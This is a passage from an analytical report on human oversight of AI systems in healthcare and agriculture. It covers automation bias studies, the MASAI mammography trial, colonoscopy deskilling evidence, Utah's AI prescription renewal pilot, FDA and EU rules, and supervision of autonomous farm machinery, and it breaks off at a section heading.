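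Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives, and wants institutions designed for that possibility. "Institutionalised distrust" borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers give citizens grounds for trust because they do not depend on officials being trustworthy. Its measures, such as rotating overseers and allowing court challenges, continue after a system is adopted, so they complement Green's. But they take time and staff, and a court challenge helps only people who know that a system was involved in their case.

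Corrêa and colleagues give three reasons for keeping a duty of human oversight even if people perform it imperfectly. People may correct some errors and biases, they can bear responsibility when an AI system cannot, and they can respond to circumstances outside the data. In their example, a teacher learns that a student with poor marks has a learning disability and adjusts the assessment.

The first reason depends on the evidence, which is discouraging on average when the system is better than the person. The second can make matters worse by creating a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. The third is the strongest, because a person can ask about things nobody thought to include in the data.

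Human review is also more likely to help when the people affected choose which cases are reviewed. The overseer who catches half of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct outputs would lower accuracy if she reviewed every output of a system that is wrong 1% of the time. But if 20 of every 100 contested decisions were wrong, she would correct 10 of those and spoil 4 of the 80 correct ones, so accuracy would improve. The right to contest a decision may therefore be worth having even where routine review is not, though it does not help patients who never learn that their scan was misread.

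### From checklist to experiment

However much the law relies on overseers, somebody has to check that they can do the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) gives examples of what a checklist might include, such as whether a stop button exists, whether overseers have received training, and whether they have been told about automation bias. Such a checklist takes little effort to apply and would identify a hospital that had done nothing, but not one whose trained radiologists missed most of the tool's errors.

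In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which wrong outputs they detect and override. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise in studying people, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment when the system or the staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for instance by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. The organisation should therefore have to set its pass mark before it sees the results.

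The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. For example, an insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose, and the doctor would have to notice it and enter the right one. Deployers would use this mode to test staff before the system goes live, and to train them.

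### A test with seeded errors

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether its radiologists catch at least 90% of the bleeds that the CT tool misses. It recruits 60 radiologists and randomly assigns 30 to work with the tool. The other 30 are the comparison group. Each of them reads the same scans as one radiologist in the first group, but without the tool's output.

Each radiologist reads 100 scans that the tool reported as clear, mixed with others that it flagged. Ten of the 100 contain bleeds that the tool actually missed and doctors later confirmed. Across 30 radiologists, this requires 300 different missed bleeds. If the tool misses 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans, the hospitals would have to search the records of about 15,000 scans to find them.

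The hospitals set three pass marks in advance:

- The radiologists with the tool find at least 279 of the 300 missed bleeds, or 93%.
- They override no more than 10% of the correct "clear" reports.
- They find nearly as many of the missed bleeds as the comparison group, with a shortfall of no more than three percentage points.

The first mark is above 90% to allow for luck. A group of radiologists with a true hit rate of only 90% would find 279 or more of the seeded errors less than 5% of the time, while a group with a true rate of 95% would do so about 95% of the time. A smaller test would fail more good overseers. With 29 seeded errors, a group would have to catch every one to give the same assurance, and a group with a true rate of 95% would manage that only 23% of the time. These figures assume that all decisions are independent, but one radiologist's decisions tend to resemble each other,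 so a real test would need more participants.

The second mark stops radiologists from passing by overriding everything. The third shows how the tool's wrong reports affect them. If they find 94% of the bleeds the tool missed, and their colleagues find 98% of the same bleeds without it, they pass the first mark, but the word "clear" has probably led them to overlook bleeds they would otherwise have seen. The tool may still do more good than harm overall, because it may help with the bleeds it flags. To judge that, the hospitals would have to compare the two groups on all the scans, weighted by how often each kind occurs in practice.

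### Why a pass may not last

In this test 10% of the "clear" reports are wrong, compared with about 2% in daily use, and that difference alone could turn a pass into a failure. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity (*d′*) of 3 and catches 95% of the seeded errors. When errors become rarer, the formula for the best criterion tells her to demand stronger evidence before she overrides. Her criterion rises by

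[ln(0.98/0.02) − ln(0.90/0.10)] / 3 ≈ 0.56

and her hit rate falls to about 86%, below the 90% that the hospitals need. She has become neither less skilled nor less careful. Using the true error rate in the test would avoid the problem, but each radiologist would then have to read 500 "clear" scans to encounter ten errors.

Radiologists who know they are being tested will also probably concentrate harder than they would at the end of a night shift, with the phone ringing and patients waiting. During the test, no manager complains about how long an override takes.

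Seeding errors during normal work would better measure daily performance, but the practice is contested. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could cause real errors. Airport screening software inserts fictional threats during normal work, but it tells the screener straight away that they were fictional. A hospital would need an equally reliable way to withdraw a false report before anyone treated the patient. If it cannot guarantee that, it can have a second radiologist reread a random sample of "clear" scans each month without seeing the first reading. This finds fewer errors, and finds them later, but they are errors that the tool made and the overseers missed during normal work.

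## How is AI overseen in healthcare?

Clinicians and health authorities oversee AI in three main ways. In the first, a clinician reviews every output before it affects a patient, as a radiologist does with the CT tool's reports. In the second, the AI sorts cases and people examine some of them more closely than others. In the third, the system acts without case-by-case review, and people rely on earlier trials, samples and statistics to judge whether it is safe. Less review saves clinicians' time but leaves fewer chances to stop a wrong output before it takes effect.

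### When a clinician reviews every output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

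| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had been unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases.

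Experience seems to protect readers from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. In cases where the AI reported an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each experience group made only 30 of these readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

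An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined cancers that an AI had missed. Their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set had unusually many AI errors, but omissions are the more dangerous error in screening because a woman who gets the all-clear usually has no further tests.

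Advice from a language model is harder to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in 2025, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

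Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. The training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group for comparison.

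*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Unlike a general warning, the rating gave physicians evidence about which outputs to doubt. It may work less well in practice. The other models had a good chance of spotting the errors because the researchers had planted them, but when a model makes a mistake naturally, other models may make the same one.

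Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Having clinicians review every output is therefore a weak form of oversight when they cannot easily tell whether the system is right. It is better suited to tasks such as colonoscopy, where software marks a suspected growth and the doctor can look at it immediately.

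### When AI decides how closely people look

MASAI, a Swedish trial whose name stands for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence, is the strongest test of the second arrangement. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which AI determined how many radiologists would read the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure:

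1. The AI gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images without any marks from the AI. For scores of 8 to 10, she then looks again with suspicious areas marked.
4. The software singles out roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
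5. Radiologists make every decision to recall a woman or to clear her, and can refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read an examination alone.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

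| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

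Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. The group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

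Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women. Screening with AI found 68 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without it. About half of the additional cancers of this kind were high-grade, which are more likely to become dangerous. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Why MASAI succeeded despite automation bias

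Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured results across all cases, in the great majority of which the AI was helpful. The two results are compatible because a screening programme can improve overall even if its radiologists accept most of the AI's errors, as long as those errors are rare. MASAI's design also made errors less damaging.

A radiologist read every examination, however low its AI score, so the AI could not clear anyone on its own. The AI mainly decided which examinations got a second reader, and it did this well. In the trial's first published results, which covered about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% of examinations that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found by screening.

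The score also indicated to radiologists how common cancer was among examinations with similar scores. According to Lång and colleagues, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as common in examinations with cancer as in those without. By Bayes' rule, a woman with that shadow has about a 61% chance of cancer if her score is 10 and about a 0.4% chance if it is between 1 and 7. A radiologist who is more willing to recall her if her score is 10 is using the score correctly. Lång and colleagues deliberately chose this design "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI".

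Reading the images before seeing any marks probably helped too, as did experience. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years. The trial tested all these features together, so it did not measure how much each one contributed.

The trial also cannot rule out automation bias. Lång and colleagues inferred that the AI caused no harmful bias because false alarms did not increase. But a radiologist might also overlook a cancer because its score is low, and the false-alarm rate is little evidence of how often that happened. The later figures on interval cancers are better evidence, and they suggest that such omissions did not outweigh the benefits. To measure the bias directly, researchers could run the AI on the control group's stored images and compare how often radiologists found low-scoring cancers with and without seeing the score.

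Lång and colleagues warn that the success may not last, because radiologists could come to rely too heavily on AI once they believe it is safe. They tested only one AI system, with one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre read all the images.

### Does working with AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

Clinicians can correct an AI system, or take over when it fails, only if they can still do the task themselves. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. The centres then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three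 months after its introduction.

In results summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths.

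The before-and-after design cannot rule out other explanations for the fall in the detection rate. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and Zhou finds it unclear whether chance alone determined who had a colonoscopy without AI. Doctors may also have spent less time inspecting the bowel, but the study did not report inspection times. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, but this cannot explain the fall because men have more adenomas, so the change should have raised the detection rate.

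Two other studies did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
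|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore be real but temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the AI, because it had not improved their results.

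*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, provides evidence against the idea that alternating between examinations with and without AI is enough to cause deskilling. It describes a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. However, doctors may have improved with practice over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill caused by AI.

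Deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk that one study supports and two do not. A better test would be a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI and regularly measures how both groups perform colonoscopies without AI. Until such a trial is done, a hospital can schedule some unassisted procedures for every doctor, to keep them in practice and to check whether their detection rates are falling.

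### Systems that act alone: eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so people with diabetes need regular screening. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects this damage from photographs without a specialist's review. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 900 people, the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the damage, which met targets set in advance.

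The arrangement protects people better from false alarms than from missed disease. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 87 of those 100 to a specialist, along with 84 people who do not have the disease. The specialist would discover the false alarms, but the 13 people with undetected disease would go unchecked until their next screening or until their sight got worse.

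This risk is easier to accept because the task is narrow, the disease usually develops slowly, and a later screening gives the system another chance to find it. Some patients would also realistically get no examination without the system. In effect, the trial and repeated screening replace a person checking each output.

### Systems that act alone: Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying a more gradual transition with an AI agent, run by the health technology company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the state calls the pilot the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. The agent covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according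 to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

A patient must first show that they are in Utah. The agent then reads their prescription history, asks about their health, and checks for warning signs and drug interactions. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a human clinician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the agent from handling controlled substances, issuing new prescriptions or changing treatment, so it can only continue a treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

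The amount of review falls in three phases. The pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems describes the first two:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- In the third phase, the pilot continues with less review. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from a law firm, says that reviewers will check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions once the initial review is over.

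Accounts differ on whether the first threshold is 250 patients overall or 250 renewals in each class of drug. Dinsmore and *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) both say that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class. A threshold of 250 patients across 192 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug and reveal almost nothing about the drugs that patients seldom renew.

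Even 250 reviews per class would probably miss a rare danger. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 included no harmful renewals, and a 29% chance that the first 1,250 included none. After that, a 10% sample would catch only about one in ten of the harmful renewals. The phases can show whether the agent generally makes sensible decisions, but detecting rare harm requires reports from pharmacists, patients and their regular doctors.

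Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the pilot after results from its first five months appeared in May 2026. The pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians reviewing renewals, and had not yet reached autonomous operation. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians had agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a recommended renewal in about 6 of every 100 cases.

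A disagreement is not necessarily an error by the agent, because physicians also disagree with each other. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they may have agreed too readily if they saw the recommendation before forming an opinion. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review. The review would be most informative if outside physicians judged the same requests without seeing the agent's recommendations.

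The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether to make the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records. Without the records, the agent may not learn that a doctor recently stopped a drug or that a blood test gave a worrying result, unless the patient mentions it. The memorandum compares this with ordinary practice, in which human doctors also renew prescriptions with incomplete information.

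### When does US law count on the clinician?

US law treats some decision software more leniently because a clinician stands between its advice and the patient. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
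- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA interpreted these conditions narrowly in its 2022 guidance, which did not exempt software that gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a particular disease. It relaxed part of this position in revised guidance in January 2026. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions, including that clinicians can review the basis for the recommendation.

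An opaque model is therefore legal, but its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. The CT tool is a device whether or not it is opaque, because it analyses images. A tool that read patients' written records and returned only an unexplained probability of a bleed in the next year would fail the fourth condition. In such cases, the regulator's assessment of the system partly replaces the clinician's assessment of each output.

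The difficult cases lie between these two. An opaque model might warn that two of a patient's drugs interact, and provide a link to the relevant guideline. A clinician can check that advice without knowing how the model found the interaction, so the "basis" of the advice is arguably open to review. But a developer could attach a plausible explanation to a prediction that no clinician can verify. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its test results. This information helps a clinician judge the software in general, but may not help her decide whether it is right about a particular patient.

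The exemption thus relies on clinicians to catch bad advice by reviewing its basis, but in the experiments with explanations they often failed to catch it. Under a stricter test, developers would have to show that clinicians who review the basis reject more wrong recommendations. The exemption also applies only to advice for health professionals, so it would not cover an agent like Doctronic's once it renews prescriptions without a clinician.

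### Watching the system as a whole

Clinicians who review an AI system's outputs one at a time cannot see some of its failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. In 1,000 such stays, about 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44 and raise about 160 false alarms. A doctor who received the alerts one at a time might notice the false alarms, but would have no list of the patients the model missed.

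Hospitals can find such problems by testing a system on their own patients before they rely on it. In local validation, the hospital runs the system on past cases with known outcomes, or on current cases without showing clinicians the results. It then compares the outputs with what happened. The developer's published accuracy cannot replace this step, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals.

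The test must also measure the right outcome. Sánchez recounts an audit of a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. A hospital that checked only the program's cost predictions would have found them accurate. When a simulation selected patients using a measure of illness instead of cost, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

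The MASAI trial shows why even an AI system that works well needs local checks. The developer had calibrated the AI to give each of its ten scores to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7% in the trial received a score of 10. Examinations with that score got a second reader, so a programme that planned its staffing around the developer's figure would have overestimated the amount of double reading. The researchers set the threshold for the riskiest 1% using scores from their own screening population.

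After a system goes into use, overseers have to watch for drift. Interval cancers are a reliable sign that screening has deteriorated, but they take up to two years to appear. Lång and colleagues therefore also monitored how many women radiologists recalled. The average before the trial was 2.1%, and a fall below it could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. At that rate, a programme that screens 5,000 women a month would recall 105 of them, and chance typically moves the number by about 10. A fall to 75 in one month would be a clear reason to investigate, although it would not show whether the AI, the radiologists or a change in the women attending was responsible.

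Updates can change a system more abruptly than drift does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but a hospital would still need to check how many healthy women now receive the top score and whether its radiologists respond to the scores as before. Lång and colleagues plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on them.

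Incident reports can reveal failures that statistics miss, such as a rare error that seriously harms one patient, but only if somebody suspects the AI. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The same report advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. These notes would help investigators tell a system error from a failure of review, and let a safety team count how often clinicians disagree with the system.

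In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, and hospitals also have reporting duties, but these rules do not cover decision software that the law does not count as a device. A hospital that uses such software therefore needs its own way of collecting reports and passing them to the developer. Otherwise, several hospitals could each see the same error once and dismiss it as an isolated case.

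## How is AI overseen in agriculture?

People who oversee AI on a farm have to watch for different problems depending on what the system does. A field robot can run someone over within seconds. A barn's ventilation controller can kill animals overnight. A program that advises on crops and pests leaves the decision to the farmer, who may not learn whether the advice was good until harvest.

| | Machines in fields | Control of livestock and greenhouses | Advice on crops and pests |
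|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual overseer** | Operator beside the field or at a screen | Farmer or grower who responds to alarms | The farmer, sometimes with an adviser |
| **Main harm** | Injured people, damaged crops, misdirected spray | Sick or dead animals, a lost crop | Lost yield, wasted or excessive pesticide |
| **When an error shows** | Seconds for a collision, weeks for a wrong dose | Minutes or hours for failed ventilation, days for a missed infection | Days to a whole season |

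### Barns and greenhouses

EU law on automatic equipment in barns predates controllers that use machine learning. Under a 1998 directive on farm animals (98/58/EC), keepers must inspect automatic equipment essential to the animals' health at least once a day. Where animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a backup system and an alarm, and must test the alarm regularly. Nobody has to watch the controller continuously, which is sensible because failures are rare and an alarm can detect them without relying on a person's attention.

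However, the alarm only detects breakdowns, and a learned controller can also fail while the ventilation equipment is working. For example, it might lower the ventilation because a faulty sensor gives a falsely cold reading. A separate thermometer with fixed limits would catch this without the farmer having to understand the controller.

Robotic milking relies on alerts too. In its 2019 decision on a petition about driverless tractors, California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board gave the robotic milker, which a cow can enter when she wants, as an example of a truly autonomous farm machine. The farmer is absent from most milkings and checks the cows that the machine flags. Suppose a herd has 300 milkings a day, one of them of a cow with an udder infection, and the machine flags 80% of infected milkings and 1% of healthy ones. It would raise nearly four alerts a day, and about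 one in five would be correct. A farmer can manage that, but if the machine flagged 5% of healthy milkings, it would raise about 15 false alarms a day, and the farmer might stop checking.

One of the few direct comparisons between AI and growers comes from greenhouses. *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming et al., 2019) describes a competition in which five teams grew cucumbers remotely for four months. Each team's algorithms chose the settings for a 96-square-metre compartment, while growers ran another compartment by hand. One team outperformed the growers. This shows that AI can run a greenhouse, but the competition measured yield, resource use and profit, not whether a grower supervising the AI would notice a bad setting in time to save the crop.

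### Why Holzinger and colleagues keep the farmer in the loop

*Digital Transformation in Smart Farm and Forest Operations Needs Human-Centered AI* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) makes the most developed case for human involvement in farm AI. It argues that farming is far more complex than driving. Soil, plants, animals and people all vary, and processes last from milliseconds for a moving machine to many years for changes in soil. Learned models can react badly to small disturbances in their data, and good labelled farm data are scarce and expensive. Farmers can make up for some of these weaknesses with experience and an understanding of how things on the farm are connected.

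Holzinger and colleagues express part of the argument through Bayes' rule, suggesting that an expert can supply the prior, the probability assigned before seeing the data. Suppose a camera reports mildew on a vine, and such reports are six times as likely for infected vines as for healthy ones. If 10% of vines are infected, the report raises the probability for this vine to 40%. A grower who knows that the vine is in a damp corner where mildew is more common, and so starts from 30%, arrives at 72%. Her knowledge helps only if it is correct. If new drainage has dried out the corner, she will spray vines that don't need it.

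In 2022, Holzinger and colleagues claimed that no AI could contribute such experience and conceptual understanding. Models have since improved greatly, so the claim is now weak for tasks such as identifying a disease from a photograph. It is stronger for facts that nobody has recorded, such as where water pools after heavy rain.

*Human-Centered AI in Smart Farming* (Holzinger, Fister and colleagues, 2024) also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find simple can be hard for AI, and argues that human oversight is necessary for social, ethical and legal reasons. The second argument would apply even if machines farmed better than people, because someone would still have to decide how much risk to impose on neighbours.

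The 2022 article sorts AI systems into four classes by their degree of autonomy:

| Class | What the system does | Farm example | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | Makes decisions without any human intervention | A robot that finds its way along the rows, detects weeds and removes them | Nothing during the task |
| **Automated** | Completes a labour-intensive task with clear goals | Guidance that keeps a harvester aligned with the crop | Attends to other parts of the harvest |
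| **Assisted** | Helps people with repetitive work | A precision sprayer that also has a manual mode | Makes the final decision and can override |
| **Augmenting** | Adds machine intelligence to a person's own | A headset that photographs leaves and displays signs of disease | Inspects the plants and decides |

The classes describe how much the machine does but don't specify who oversees it. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the assisted and automated classes overlap closely, and machine guidance appears in both. The autonomous class is the most misleading for planning oversight. The weed-detection studies they review report accuracies of 60% to 90% under ideal test conditions, so a farm using an autonomous robot with that accuracy would still need somebody to check its work.

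The 2022 article is a review and a research agenda, and little of the programme had been tested. It does cite some measurements, such as a trial in a Missouri cornfield where a sensor that adjusted the nitrogen dose saved 11% of the fertiliser without reducing the yield. This is evidence for the sensor but not for human oversight, since nobody compared farmers who oversaw the sensor with farmers who left it alone.

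The proposals for robots have three stages. Developers would first train robots in simulation. They would then use imperfect data from real farms, while experts checked whether the robot was relying on plausible principles or accidental correlations. In the last stage, the robot would explain its decisions, learn from the farmer's feedback and recognise when it can act alone. The 2024 paper also presents Agriculture 5.0, a framework for balancing technology with the needs and abilities of the people involved.

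*From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0* extends the programme to forests, where navigation is harder. Tree cover can make satellite positions wrong by 50 metres or more, according to Holzinger and colleagues, so a forest machine needs another way to locate itself, such as matching the trees around it to a map. The best measured results come from machines that a person still drives. When the operator steered the crane's tip and software moved the joints, loading logs took 5.2% less time and unloading 7.9% less. A 2021 review by Visser and Obi found almost no information on actual productivity gains from autonomous prototypes.

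### What a robot's supervisor must know under EU law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, defines a role for the person who supervises an autonomous machine. The role applies to mobile machinery that can operate safely in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. The supervisor monitors the machine remotely, though not necessarily continuously, through what the regulation calls a supervisory function.

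The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe position. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisor can remotely only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are operating. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine must not run.

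In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the regulation requires the supervisor to have a lot of epistemic access but deliberately limits their causal power. The limit is reasonable, because a person who sees a vineyard through two cameras could do more harm by steering the machine than by stopping it. It also makes the supervisor the second safeguard. The first is that the machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, animals and obstacles itself.

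The alerts are the weak point, because a robot that mistakes a crouching picker for a post will neither stop nor raise an alert. The supervisor will then intervene only if they happen to be watching the video, and the regulation doesn't limit how many machines they may have on their screen.

The regulation excludes tractors, which have their own EU approval system, so these rules do not apply to many driverless farm vehicles. That system defines a tractor partly by a design speed of at least 6 kilometres an hour, so a robot mower designed to travel more slowly counts as machinery and needs a supervisory function. A driverless tractor pulling a mower may not need one.

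The AI Act won't directly fill the gap. Annex I lists the product laws that the Act works alongside, and most of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, apply directly only to high-risk AI in products under Section A. Tractors were in Section B from the start, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery there as well. For Section B products, oversight requirements have to come through the product's own legislation. This spares manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but it also means that Article 26 does not create a legal duty to train the person supervising a farm robot.

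A field experiment supports the regulation's emphasis on what the supervisor can see. In *HRI usability evaluation of interaction modes for a teleoperated agricultural robotic sprayer*, Adamides and colleagues (2017) had 30 people drive a robot along a vineyard and spray grape clusters. Each person tried eight interfaces, which combined two kinds of display, two kinds of controls and one or several camera views. The number and placement of the views mattered most. Using a headset instead of a screen significantly affected only how demanding the task felt.

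However, the participants were driving throughout, which kept them attentive. The experiment therefore can't show how well people notice a rare problem after hours without one, as the supervisor of an autonomous sprayer must. The study of robots in simulated tunnels is closer to this situation and found that novices tend to step in too early, but it included no bystanders whom a robot could injure.

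### California and the empty driver's seat

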